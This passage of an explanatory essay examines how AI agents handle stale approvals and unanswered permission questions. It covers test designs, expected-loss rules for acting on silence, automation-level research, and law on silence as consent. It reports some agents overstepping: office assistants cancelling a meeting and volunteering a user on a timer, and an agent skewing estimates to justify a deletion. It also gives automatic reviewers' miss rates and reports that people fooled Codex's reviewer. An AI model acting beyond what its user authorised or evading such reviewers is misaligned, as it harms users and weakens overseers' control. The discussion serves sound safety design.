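> [Book for £515] [Don't book] [Suggest something else]
>
> Fare and calendar as of 09:01 today. [See the earlier question and answer]

The heading comes first because Shah has already said yes and probably thinks she has a ticket. The message leaves out the airport, the cabin and the company card, which haven't changed, but links to the full record in case she has forgotten them. It repeats that the ticket is non-refundable because she is about to risk a larger sum. The button states the amount so that she can't approve £515 while thinking of £420. The software shouldn't preselect "Book" because of her earlier answer.

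Her reply creates a new approval with its own identifier, observation time and expiry. If the recheck fails again, the agent should ask a different question, such as "Shall I book any morning flight on Friday for up to £550?", rather than send a third version of the same one.

### Testing for stale approvals

A test in which nothing changes while the agent waits is like the Paused condition and can't reveal a stale approval. The tester has to change the facts deliberately:

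| Test | What the tester does | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Change before the answer | Raises the fare on Saturday, then approves Friday's question on Monday | No purchase at the new fare without a new yes |
| Change after the answer | Approves the booking, then moves the meeting before the order goes out | No purchase, and a new question that names the change |
| Answer delivered twice | Sends the same yes again, once during the purchase and once after it | One ticket |
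| Restart during the wait | Stops the software on Saturday and starts it again on Sunday | The question is still open, with Friday's observation time, and nobody has bought anything |

A one-use approval, like the one Zhang and colleagues built into EffectMatch, should pass the duplicate-answer test. The restart test can reveal a less obvious fault. If the software saves the question but resets the observation time when it starts up, a fare checked on Friday will appear current on Sunday.

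Each test also needs a version with a harmless change, such as a fall in the number of seats left, after which the purchase should go through. Otherwise, a system that never books anything would pass every test except the one with a duplicate answer. A tester can also pause the software between the recheck and the order, as Zheng and colleagues did, and make the change during the pause. A conditional order will pass this test but a plain recheck will fail it, and the designer then knows that the remaining risk depends on the length of the gap.

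Suppose the system passes every run. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The browser study had 140 clean runs, which gives an upper limit of 2.1%. Its stress test later found failure rates of 0.2% and 0.3%. This is consistent with the first result, because 140 runs have a 66% chance of showing no failures if the true rate is 0.3%. A tester needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

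Even then, the claim covers only the conditions of the test, including the kinds of change that the tester chose. Repeated runs of the same page are not independent samples of the web, and if the software behaves identically every time, 3,000 repeats show no more than one. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the method that wrote conditions into the update had no failures in 3,520 trials, which gives an upper limit of 0.09% on the failure rate. It then failed every trial with the five hazards that its conditions didn't cover. Once the basic tests pass, a tester is likely to find more faults by adding new kinds of change than by repeating the old ones.

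## Choosing what the agent does when nobody answers

Since A. Shah may not answer the new question either, the designer has to settle beforehand what the agent does if the deadline passes without a reply. For the £420 fare, the choices are:

| Response | What the agent does | Reason to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Leaves the question open | Shah keeps the decision | The fare may rise or the seat may go |
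| Fail closed | Drops the booking at the deadline and tells Shah | Nobody pays for an unwanted ticket | Shah may have no way to reach the meeting |
| Continue with other work | Compares hotels and prepares the agenda | The weekend isn't wasted | A no makes some of the work useless |
| Take a reversible step | Places a free hold on the seat | Shah can still decide either way | The hold may end before she returns |
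| Ask someone else | Sends the question to her manager | Another person may be available | The manager may not know whether she needs to go |
| Use an automatic reviewer | Has a second model judge the purchase | It answers within seconds | It doesn't know what Shah wants |
| Act on a timed default | Buys the ticket at 09:00 on Monday | The task gets done | Nobody agreed to the purchase |

To *fail closed* is to treat a missing answer as a refusal. Over the weekend, the agent buys nothing whether it fails closed or keeps waiting. If the question is still open when Shah says yes on Monday, her answer can start the purchase once the software has refreshed the facts, but if the system has failed closed, her answer comes too late and the agent has to ask again. Failing closed is usually safer for a purchase, but it can be the wrong choice when inaction causes the harm. An agent that asks whether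 to renew the company's web address and treats silence as a no could lose the address at midnight.

While it waits, the agent can safely continue other work that would do no harm if the request were refused. For example, it can compare hotels, but it can't safely tell the client that Shah is coming.

A reversible step must still be reversible when the person returns. Suppose the airline lets customers cancel free of charge for 24 hours. If the agent buys a ticket at 17:00 on Friday, free cancellation ends at 17:00 on Saturday, so a person who returns on Monday is too late to use it.

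Asking someone else helps only if that person has authority over the purchase. If Shah and her manager each have a 50% chance of replying in time, and their chances are independent, the agent has a 75% chance of hearing from at least one of them. The gain is smaller at a weekend, when both are likely to be away at the same time. The designer can also combine responses. For example, the agent could hold the seat, ask Shah, ask her manager on Saturday morning and release the seat on Monday at noon.

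### When silence carries information

The case for a timed default is strongest when people who object usually speak up. In another example, an agent manages computers that a company rents by the hour. At 15:00 it finds one that appears idle and asks the owner whether to delete it. By 19:00 she hasn't replied. Suppose 20% of owners object to such a deletion. Suppose also that, among owners who see the question, 90% of objectors and 50% of the others reply in time.

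Here is what happens to 1,000 such questions, first if every owner sees the question and then if only 30% do:

| | Everyone sees it | 30% see it |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors who stay silent, out of 200 | 20 | 146 |
| Others who stay silent, out of 800 | 400 | 680 |
| All silent owners | 420 | 826 |
| Share of silent owners who object | 4.8% | 17.7% |

In the second column, 60 of the 200 objectors see the question and 54 of them reply, which leaves 146 silent. Of the other 800 owners, 240 see it and 120 reply, which leaves 680 silent. Silence therefore lowers the chance that an owner objects from 20% to about 5% when everyone has seen the question, but only to about 18% when most haven't.

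This is Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a cause after an observation. Let *o* be the share of people who object, *s* the share who see the question, *a* the share of objectors who reply once they have seen it, and *b* the same share for everyone else. Someone who objects stays silent with probability 1 − sa, so

P(objects | silent) = o(1 − sa) / [o(1 − sa) + (1 − o)(1 − sb)]

This is 0.02/0.42 when s = 1 and 0.146/0.826 when s = 0.3. The formula assumes that objectors are as likely as others to see the question.

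Silence lowers the chance of an objection only if *a* is greater than *b*. If objectors and non-objectors reply at the same rate, the chance stays at 20%, and if objectors reply less often, it rises. Objectors may reply less often because people tap "yes" at once when they agree but put off a refusal that they would have to explain. If the two rates are swapped, so that 50% of objectors and 90% of the others reply, 56% of the silent owners object even though everyone saw the question.

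Recording who has opened the question is more useful than extending the deadline. In the 30% case, 126 of the 826 silent owners had seen the question and 700 hadn't. The chance of an objection is 4.8% among those who had seen it and still 20% among those who hadn't, so the average of 17.7% is too high for the first group and too low for the second. With a record of who opened the question, the software can treat silence differently for each group, though people don't always read the messages they open.

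### Comparing the harm with the cost of waiting

The owner starts work again at 09:00, 14 hours after the deadline. Waiting for her costs £10 an hour, or £140 in total. If she needs the machine, deleting it destroys work worth £1,000.

Let *q* be the chance that a silent owner objects, *H* the harm of an unwanted action and *C* the cost of further waiting. Acting at 19:00 carries an expected loss of qH. Waiting costs *C* but lets the owner prevent the harm. The agent should act only if

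qH < C

If everyone saw the question, qH is 0.048 × £1,000, or about £48. That is less than £140, so under the rule the agent deletes the machine. If 30% saw it, qH is about £177 and the agent waits. The decision changes when *q* reaches C/H, which is 14% here. With the reply rates above, that happens when about 61% of owners have seen the question.

The rule slightly overstates the cost of waiting, because the £140 is wasted only if the owner would have agreed. If she needs the machine, she would have paid for the night anyway. The stricter comparison, qH < (1 − q)C, leads to the same decisions, with £48 against £133 in the first case and £177 against £115 in the second.

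A more troubling assumption is that the owner will answer at 09:00. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that she does, and the agent will delete the machine at 09:00 if she doesn't. Waiting then prevents only half of the expected harm, or about £88 in the second case, and costs £140, so the calculation now favours deleting at 19:00. The agent therefore acts sooner, possibly against the owner's wishes, when she is harder to reach. A designer who finds that unacceptable, as most owners would, has to change the agent's options rather than the deadline.

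Saving a copy of the disk before switching the machine off would do that. If the copy costs £5 and restoring it costs the owner £30 of her time, the expected loss in the second case is £5 + 0.177 × £30, or about £10, which is far better than deleting the machine or leaving it on. The precise value of *q* also becomes unimportant, because the loss would be at most £35 even if every silent owner objected.

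### Where the calculation fails

The value of *H* is hard to estimate when an action can't be undone. Suppose one unwanted deletion in 200 destroys the only copy of research data worth £1 million. The average harm rises from £1,000 to about £6,000, and the expected loss from acting on silence that looked safe rises from £48 to about £285. The designer may have no warning of this, because a record of 100 unwanted deletions has a 61% chance of containing no such disaster. When nobody can set an upper limit on the harm, it is safer to rule out acting on silence, whatever the formula gives.

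Harm to other people needs a separate test. If a colleague's results are on the machine, the owner's silence doesn't show whether the colleague would object, because the colleague never received the question. The company would save £140 while the colleague would lose the work. Adding the colleague's loss to *H* makes the sum more accurate but doesn't give the owner the right to risk the colleague's work. The agent should ask the colleague or leave the machine alone.

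The calculation is also easy to skew if the agent supplies the probabilities. Suppose the agent assumes that 70% of owners saw the question when only 30% did. It would put the chance of an objection at 12.5% and the expected harm at £125, so it would discard the machine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a safeguard for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, warns that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The designer should therefore take the estimates from records that the agent can't edit, and set them before the question goes out.

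A designer can measure *q* directly by holding back the action for a trial period and following up with silent owners until they answer. If five out of 100 object, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 2% to 11%, all below the 14% limit. But the sample will leave out owners who never answer, and the default matters most for them.

The rule treats silence only as evidence about what someone wants. It doesn't settle whether the agent is entitled to act on that evidence.

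### Acting if approved and acting unless vetoed

Engineers described this choice long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance, presents a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so silence stops the action. At level 6, the computer goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, so silence permits it.

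The original level 6 required more than a countdown. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) quote its wording, which says the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". They point out that this assumes someone is watching while the computer works. A user who is away for the weekend isn't watching, so a timer set on Friday evening may look like level 6 but give her no chance to veto the action. Johnson and colleagues also note that the scale covered a single decision and that later researchers applied it to whole systems.

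Acting on silence can be right when waiting would be disastrous. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes over and avoids the collision. In the rule's terms, *C* is the aircraft and probably the pilot's life, while an unwanted climb does comparatively little harm. The silence also suggests that the pilot is unconscious or hasn't heard the warning, because otherwise the pilot would have every reason to react.

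Inagaki also analysed a decision in which both choices are dangerous. An engine fails during take-off, and the pilot has one or two seconds to decide whether to stop or continue. The standard rule is to stop below a certain speed, called V1, and above it to take off and make an emergency landing. Inagaki compared the expected losses, allowing for false alarms and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. Inagaki concluded that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances. Designers of office software can borrow the idea that the right default may change as the deadline gets closer.

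Inagaki reports a simulation of an emergency at a nuclear power station, in which he and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 7 the computer acts first and then informs the human. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish the procedure, but level 7 put the least mental load on the operator, who did not have to decide whether to veto.

### Experiments on consent and exception

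Aviation researchers call the two arrangements *management by consent*, in which the machine can't act without explicit approval, and *management by exception*, in which it acts unless somebody intervenes. *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred consent, mainly because they wanted to keep control. Their preference moved towards exception when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or faced a less critical task. Those are sensible conditions for using a timer, but these findings don't show how well either arrangement worked.

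Human consent was an unreliable safeguard in an experiment reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either between goals in the instruction or between the instruction and how the aircraft's automation would carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation was about to do more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the errors to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what the automation would do.

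An explicit yes is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, but that doesn't make silence stronger evidence. The pilots at least had the instruction in front of them, while someone who never reads the question has no chance to notice a conflict.

Management by exception makes it hard to know when to intervene. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked air traffic controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers to work through invented incidents in a future system where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers step in only when necessary. Early intervention was hard to justify because it reduced traffic and there was little evidence of trouble. Controllers who intervened late had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. An automatic alarm didn't solve this, because its threshold was typically too early or too late.

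Dekker and Woods also recall a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors often let faults get worse because they couldn't easily see what the control system was doing and weren't sure whether stepping in would interfere with it. In the calculation above, this doubt lowers *a*, the share of objectors who reply, and makes silence less informative. A veto message that shows exactly what the agent will do, and what happens if the user presses "stop", should raise *a*.

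### Office assistants that took over after five minutes

One early group of office agents had both faults, first waiting without limit and later acting on a timer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes them. Each member of a research group at the University of Southern California had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user for presentations.

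The first Fridays learned from their users' past choices when to act and when to ask. After asking, an agent waited indefinitely. Colleagues would arrive for a meeting and sit there because the agent of a missing person was still waiting for his answer. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which the agent decided for itself. Colleagues waited less, but other things went wrong:

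- One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had drawn too general a lesson from a few examples, and the time limit then let it act on that lesson.
- A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

When the time limit ran out, the decision passed to an agent that had asked because it wasn't good at making that decision. The third failure shows that a harmless step can become a nuisance when repeated, so a limit on each step isn't enough.

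The researchers replaced the fixed time limit with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which plan who gets to decide, in what order and for how long. They write H(5)A for a strategy in which the human has five minutes to answer and the agent then decides. A strategy can also include *D*, a change to the arrangements that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes.

To compare strategies, they combine the quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply at each moment, and the cost of delay. For a strategy that asks the human until time *T* and then lets the agent decide, the expected value is

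∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, *Q_H* and *Q_A* are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the value lost by waiting until *t*. The first part covers replies that come in time, and the second covers silence.

An example with invented numbers shows how *D* can help. At 13:55, Friday asks its user whether he will make a 14:00 meeting. His decision is worth 10 points and the agent's guess is worth 2. There is a 50% chance that he replies by 14:00 and a further 30% chance that he replies between 14:00 and 14:15, with every moment in that period equally likely. After 14:00, each minute that the people in the room are kept waiting subtracts 1 point. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes subtracts 1 point in total.

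| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides at 14:00 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 | 6.0 |
| Everyone waits in the room until 14:15, then the agent decides | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 7.5) + 0.2 × (2 − 15) | 3.2 |
| The agent postpones the meeting at 14:00, then decides at 14:15 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (2 − 1) | 7.9 |

Waiting longer is the worst choice when other people bear the delay. It is the best choice if the agent can first limit the harm the delay would cause, for example by holding a seat for Shah.

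The revised agents ran for several months and made thousands of decisions about when to act or ask. Scerri and colleagues judged those decisions consistently sensible, but they were assessing their own system in their own office. Users could also forbid particular actions or require the agent to ask them, whatever the calculation recommended. A company could use the same kind of override to prevent an agent from deleting things or making large purchases just because a timer ran out.

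### Passing the decision to an automatic reviewer

In 2026, makers of coding agents began replacing many permission questions with a second model that approves or blocks each action, so users have far fewer questions to miss.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version, which is part of its coding agent Claude Code. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. For other actions, a model quickly decides whether to allow or block them, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning about it before making a final decision. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow an action.

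The second look removes most needless refusals but lets more bad actions through. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 0.4% when followed by the second look. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick decision alone missed 6.6%, compared with 17% when followed by the second look. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

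In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history. An automatic reviewer can thus extend an approval to an action it didn't cover, just as a loose approval record can. This reviewer also doesn't receive the results that the agent's tools return, so it couldn't detect from a calendar lookup that Shah's meeting had moved. It would need to be paired with a recheck.

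Anthropic later compared auto mode with people in a study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

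Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both missed another 110. Asking the testers as well as auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands during a session, refusing about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

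This is good evidence that people who face a stream of requests stop reading them. It is weaker evidence about Shah, who comes back to one question about her own trip and her company's money, whereas the testers had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so people seem to read some questions more carefully. The study with the testers also measured only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

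OpenAI reports similar gains for Auto-review, the safeguard in Codex. Most Codex actions run in a *sandbox*, a restricted area that limits what they can affect, and Auto-review judges requests to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, Trębacz and colleagues give these figures:

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
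| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have produced 720 questions instead of three. The sample doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals a careful person would have refused. To measure such errors, the researchers used mostly artificial tests, in which Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of selected attacks hidden in material the agent reads. The second figure fell to 90.2% when they included attacks that delete or alter data, although they considered many of the attacks it missed too minor to block. People trying to deceive Auto-review also got it to approve commands it should have refused.

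Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the tests for a product it sells. Their figures can't be compared, because the companies tested different actions and defined a bad action differently. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI write that nobody should treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Even with a reviewer, an agent needs a rule about silence, because the reviewer can refuse an action while the user is away. Claude Code gives the agent the reason for a refusal and lets it look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a screen on which to ask, it stops altogether, which is a way of failing closed.

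Reviewers are most useful for questions that somebody could answer from written rules, such as whether a command would send private files to a public website. Written rules don't settle whether a user would rather fly in the morning or the evening. In the idle computer example, a reviewer could confirm that the owner never authorised the deletion, but it couldn't find out that she had left unsaved results on the machine and planned to collect them in the morning.

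## When silence can count as consent

In the idle computer example, only about 5% of the owners who saw the question and stayed silent objected to the deletion, which supports predicting that a silent owner would probably say yes. But deleting the computer when a timer runs out also requires that the owner's silence gives the agent permission. Better records of past replies can improve the prediction, but they can't establish that silence gives permission.

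If a reliable prediction were enough, the agent wouldn't need the owner's silence. If a survey found that 95% of owners agree to such deletions, the agent would be equally sure before asking anyone, and could delete the computers without asking. Most people would reject that, because they think of consent as an act by one person that changes what another may do. A neighbour who is 95% sure that a car's owner would lend it still has to ask for the keys. The agreement of most owners also can't give the agent permission to destroy the work of an owner who objects.

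Silence can also authorise an action when it is weak evidence that the silent party approves. American companies may complete many mergers once a waiting period ends, even if the officials who let it run out dislike the deal. Whether silence authorises an action therefore depends on the rules that govern the parties, and most of those rules do not treat silence as consent by default.

### Silence in contract law

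The English case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862) is a useful test because the silent person really did agree. Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John, but they had misunderstood each other about the price. He wrote to suggest splitting the difference and added, "if I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine" (quoted in Australian Contract Law's *Felthouse v Bindley*). The nephew didn't reply, but he told Bindley, the auctioneer selling his farm stock, to leave the horse out of the sale. Bindley sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him.

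The court accepted that the nephew had meant his uncle to have the horse at that price. The uncle still lost, because the nephew had not communicated his acceptance before the auction, and the uncle had no right to impose a sale that the nephew could avoid only by writing back. The message "I'll book at 09:00 on Monday unless you tell me not to" has the same form as the uncle's letter, so A. Shah's silence would not count as consent even if the agent had guessed correctly what Shah wanted.

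C. Miller criticised the decision in the *Modern Law Review* in 1972, arguing that the nephew had shown his agreement by his instruction to the auctioneer. Miller also argued that, against an outsider such as Bindley, the nephew's willingness was enough even if he had done nothing. A later English judgment cast doubt on the article. The broader argument concerns claims against outsiders, so it offers little support for using a timer to bind the person who stayed silent. However, one of the judges in the original case thought it would have been harder if the uncle had sued the nephew instead.

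American contract law has a short list of exceptions. Under § 69 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), silence can amount to acceptance if:

- the silent person takes the benefit of services after a reasonable chance to refuse them, with reason to know that the other side expects payment
- the person making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and the silent person intends to accept by staying silent
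- earlier dealings, or something else, make it reasonable to expect the silent person to speak up if they don't accept.

A separate provision covers people who treat the offered goods as their own.

The uncle might have won under the exception for intended silence, which leaves the choice with the person who says nothing. Under that exception, Shah accepted if she read the question and decided to let the deadline pass as her answer, but not if she missed the question because she was on a plane. The agent's log doesn't show which of these happened.

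Earlier dealings are easier to prove. In *Hobbs v Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), a supplier sent eelskins to a whip maker that had accepted and paid for several similar batches before. The company kept the skins for months without replying, and the highest court in Massachusetts held that it had to pay. If the travel agent had booked five trips after unanswered notices, and Shah had used and paid for them all, the two might have a similar practice. It would cover only trips like those five. Shah would also need to have known how the bookings were made, so five charges to a company card she never checks would not be enough.

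These rules may not protect Shah from the airline, which receives an ordinary order and doesn't know she never answered. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every American state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Shah might owe the airline £515 for a ticket she never agreed to buy, and have a complaint only against whoever set the timer. The rule between user and agent matters more as a result, because the purchase may be binding by the time she finds out.

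### Silence in privacy law

European privacy law is stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data requires a clear affirmative act that is specific and informed. Recital 32, in the regulation's preamble, rules out "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity" as consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this standard in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery. Its entry form had a pre-ticked box that let the company store cookies, small files it used to track visitors for advertising. Anyone who objected had to untick the box. The court held that leaving it ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether the visitor had agreed or had simply not read the text beside the box, or even noticed it. The court also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies,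 because it showed only that the visitor wanted to enter.

The court's reasoning about the untouched box resembles the earlier point about owners who never saw the question. Its point about the button is new, and it applies to an agent with several questions open. Shah's approval of a trip does not cover the travel insurance that the airline adds at checkout. Under a similar rule in the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, buyers can recover an extra payment if the trader collected it through a default that they had to reject to avoid paying.

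The GDPR allows some uses of personal data without consent. A company can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead, and the person then has a right to object. The company must justify the use on those grounds and not claim consent. Agent designers can make the same distinction in their logs. If a timer runs out, the record should read "no reply by 09:00, default taken" rather than "approved", so that the default isn't later mistaken for Shah's decision.

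### Negative options in American law

American consumer law permits sellers to rely on silence, under conditions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of that law, explains them in *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). A *negative option* is any term that lets a seller treat a customer's silence, or failure to act, as acceptance of an offer. There are four common types:

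- a product-of-the-month club, which announces each item and sends it unless the customer declines
- regular deliveries, such as bottled water, that continue until the customer cancels
- a subscription that renews itself when it expires
- a free or cheap trial that turns into a paid service.

The club is the closest of these to a timed default, because the customer receives a new notice before each purchase. A 1973 FTC rule requires such a club to explain its main terms clearly before anyone joins, including how to decline an item and the member's right to cancel. Members must have at least ten days to reject each selection. If a member gets less time, the club must credit the returned item and the postage. A valid sale therefore requires an explicit agreement to join, then notice and time to object each time. The travel agent in the original story offered Shah no such agreement and little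 chance to object over a weekend.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010, covers negative options sold over the internet. Before charging a customer, the seller must disclose the material terms and obtain express informed consent. It must also provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

In 2024, the FTC extended its 1973 rule to all negative options in every medium. The new version prohibited misrepresentations and required disclosure, express consent and simple cancellation. The Eighth Circuit federal appeals court vacated it on 8 July 2025, six days before companies had to comply in full, because the FTC had not done a preliminary regulatory analysis that the law requires. The ruling was procedural and did not reject the consumer protections themselves. It restored the 1973 rule, which by the FTC's estimate applied to only 25 sellers in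 2024.

The FTC decided not to appeal and restarted the rulemaking, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026) reports. In March 2026, it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency asks whether to write a rule and what it should contain. Comments were due by 13 April. According to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), the FTC may then propose a rule or specific amendments, or do nothing more. On 19 November 2026, BCLP's *Leaving New York, Never Easy, But Now A Little Easier* (2026) still described the federal effort as "initial steps".

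| Law | What it covers | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC rule of 1973 | Clubs that announce each item in advance | In force again |
| ROSCA (2010) | Negative options sold over the internet | In force |
| FTC amendments of 2024 | All negative options | Vacated |
| A new FTC rule | Not yet decided | At an early stage |

Enforcement has continued without the wider rule. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the FTC started five cases over negative options and approved six settlements. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* reports that on 2 October 2026 the FTC joined Utah and Nevada in suing a contact lens retailer, partly for allegedly failing to make clear how to cancel its AutoRefill subscription. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) covers a later suit against the restaurant software company Toast over alleged hidden fees and subscription practices.

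State and local laws add duties. According to BCLP, a business that breaks New York City's cancellation rule has been liable since 1 October 2026 for charges after the customer's first attempt to cancel, even if that attempt failed. An agent should treat objections the same way. If Shah replies "hang on, not sure" instead of pressing the stop button, the timer should stop.

Whether these laws would apply to an agent's timer depends on who is selling. If a travel company runs the agent, sells the trips itself and treats an unanswered question as an order, its offer fits the FTC's definition closely. If the agent is Shah's own tool and buys from an independent airline, the airline receives an order and does not rely on Shah's silence. The negative-option rules may not cover the tool's designer, but Shah faces the same risk of an unwanted charge.

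### How often people keep paying for things they don't want

The FTC received more than 90 complaints a day about negative options in 2025, up from at least 33 a day in late 2020. Complaints are a poor measure of how many silent customers object, because they also rise with the number of subscriptions and because someone who hasn't noticed a charge can't complain about it.

*Selling Subscriptions* (2023), by the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, uses records from a large card network to study ten popular subscription services. Normally, a subscriber who does nothing keeps the subscription. But when a bank replaces an expired or missing card, the subscriber may have to enter the new number to keep the subscription, so doing nothing can end it. Cancellations rose sharply when cards were replaced. Using a model, the paper estimates that inattention raised revenue by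 between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what the services would have earned if customers were always attentive.

An example with invented numbers shows how the gap can become so large. Suppose 5% of the subscribers who still want a service lose interest each month, so they want it for an average of 1/0.05 = 20 months. Once they have lost interest, suppose they have a 10% chance each month of noticing the charge and cancelling, so they pay for another 1/0.10 = 10 months on average. Revenue is then 50% higher than if they cancelled at once, and a third of all payments come from people who no longer want the service, though the seller sees those payments as renewals.

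Some people whose subscriptions lapsed in the card study may have liked the service and never got round to entering the new number. That possibility doesn't support designers who want to treat silence as a choice, because it means that inaction is a poor guide to people's wishes whether the rule is to renew or to cancel when they do nothing.

Experiments on defaults show a similar pattern across many kinds of decision. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared people who had to opt out of an option with people who had to opt in. Preselecting an option raised the rate at which people ended up with it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If 50 out of 100 people would choose an option when they had to opt in, an effect of that size would mean about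 75 ended up with it when they had to opt out. About 25 of those 75 would have gone without it if they had needed to opt in.

The results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that making an option the default made people less likely to choose it. The effect was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. A message such as "I plan to book the 08:10 flight" could create both impressions. Following a recommendation can be a sensible decision, so the 25 people weren't necessarily careless. But a timer runs out in the same way whether someone trusted the agent's judgment or never thought about the question.

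### Institutions that run on silence

Some serious institutions nevertheless let important actions go ahead when nobody objects.

**Merger review.** Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days. The waiting period starts only when the agencies have received complete filings. If the last day falls on a weekend or a public holiday, the period runs to the next working day. The agencies can extend it by asking for more information. If they do nothing, the companies may complete the merger, but must file again if they haven't done so within a year.

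The agencies' silence is not approval, because under the Act they can still challenge the merger later. The end of the waiting period lifts a temporary ban, and the companies carry the risk that the government will sue. The one-year limit also shows that permission gained through silence needs an expiry as much as explicit approval does.

**Trials of new drugs.** A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a hold, which it can also do after the trial has started. Even if the FDA stays silent, an ethics board must approve the study and, with narrow exceptions, participants must give informed consent. A patient's silence doesn't count as consent, even after a deadline has passed.

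The Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain widely used free software, lets contributors proceed with many changes if nobody objects, a practice called lazy consensus. Contributors commonly announce a proposal on a mailing list and wait at least 72 hours, so that people in different time zones have time to see it. Someone with voting rights can block a change to the code by giving a technical reason, and the project can reverse a change that turns out badly. But a new release needs at least three votes in favour and more votes for it than against, because the foundation can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

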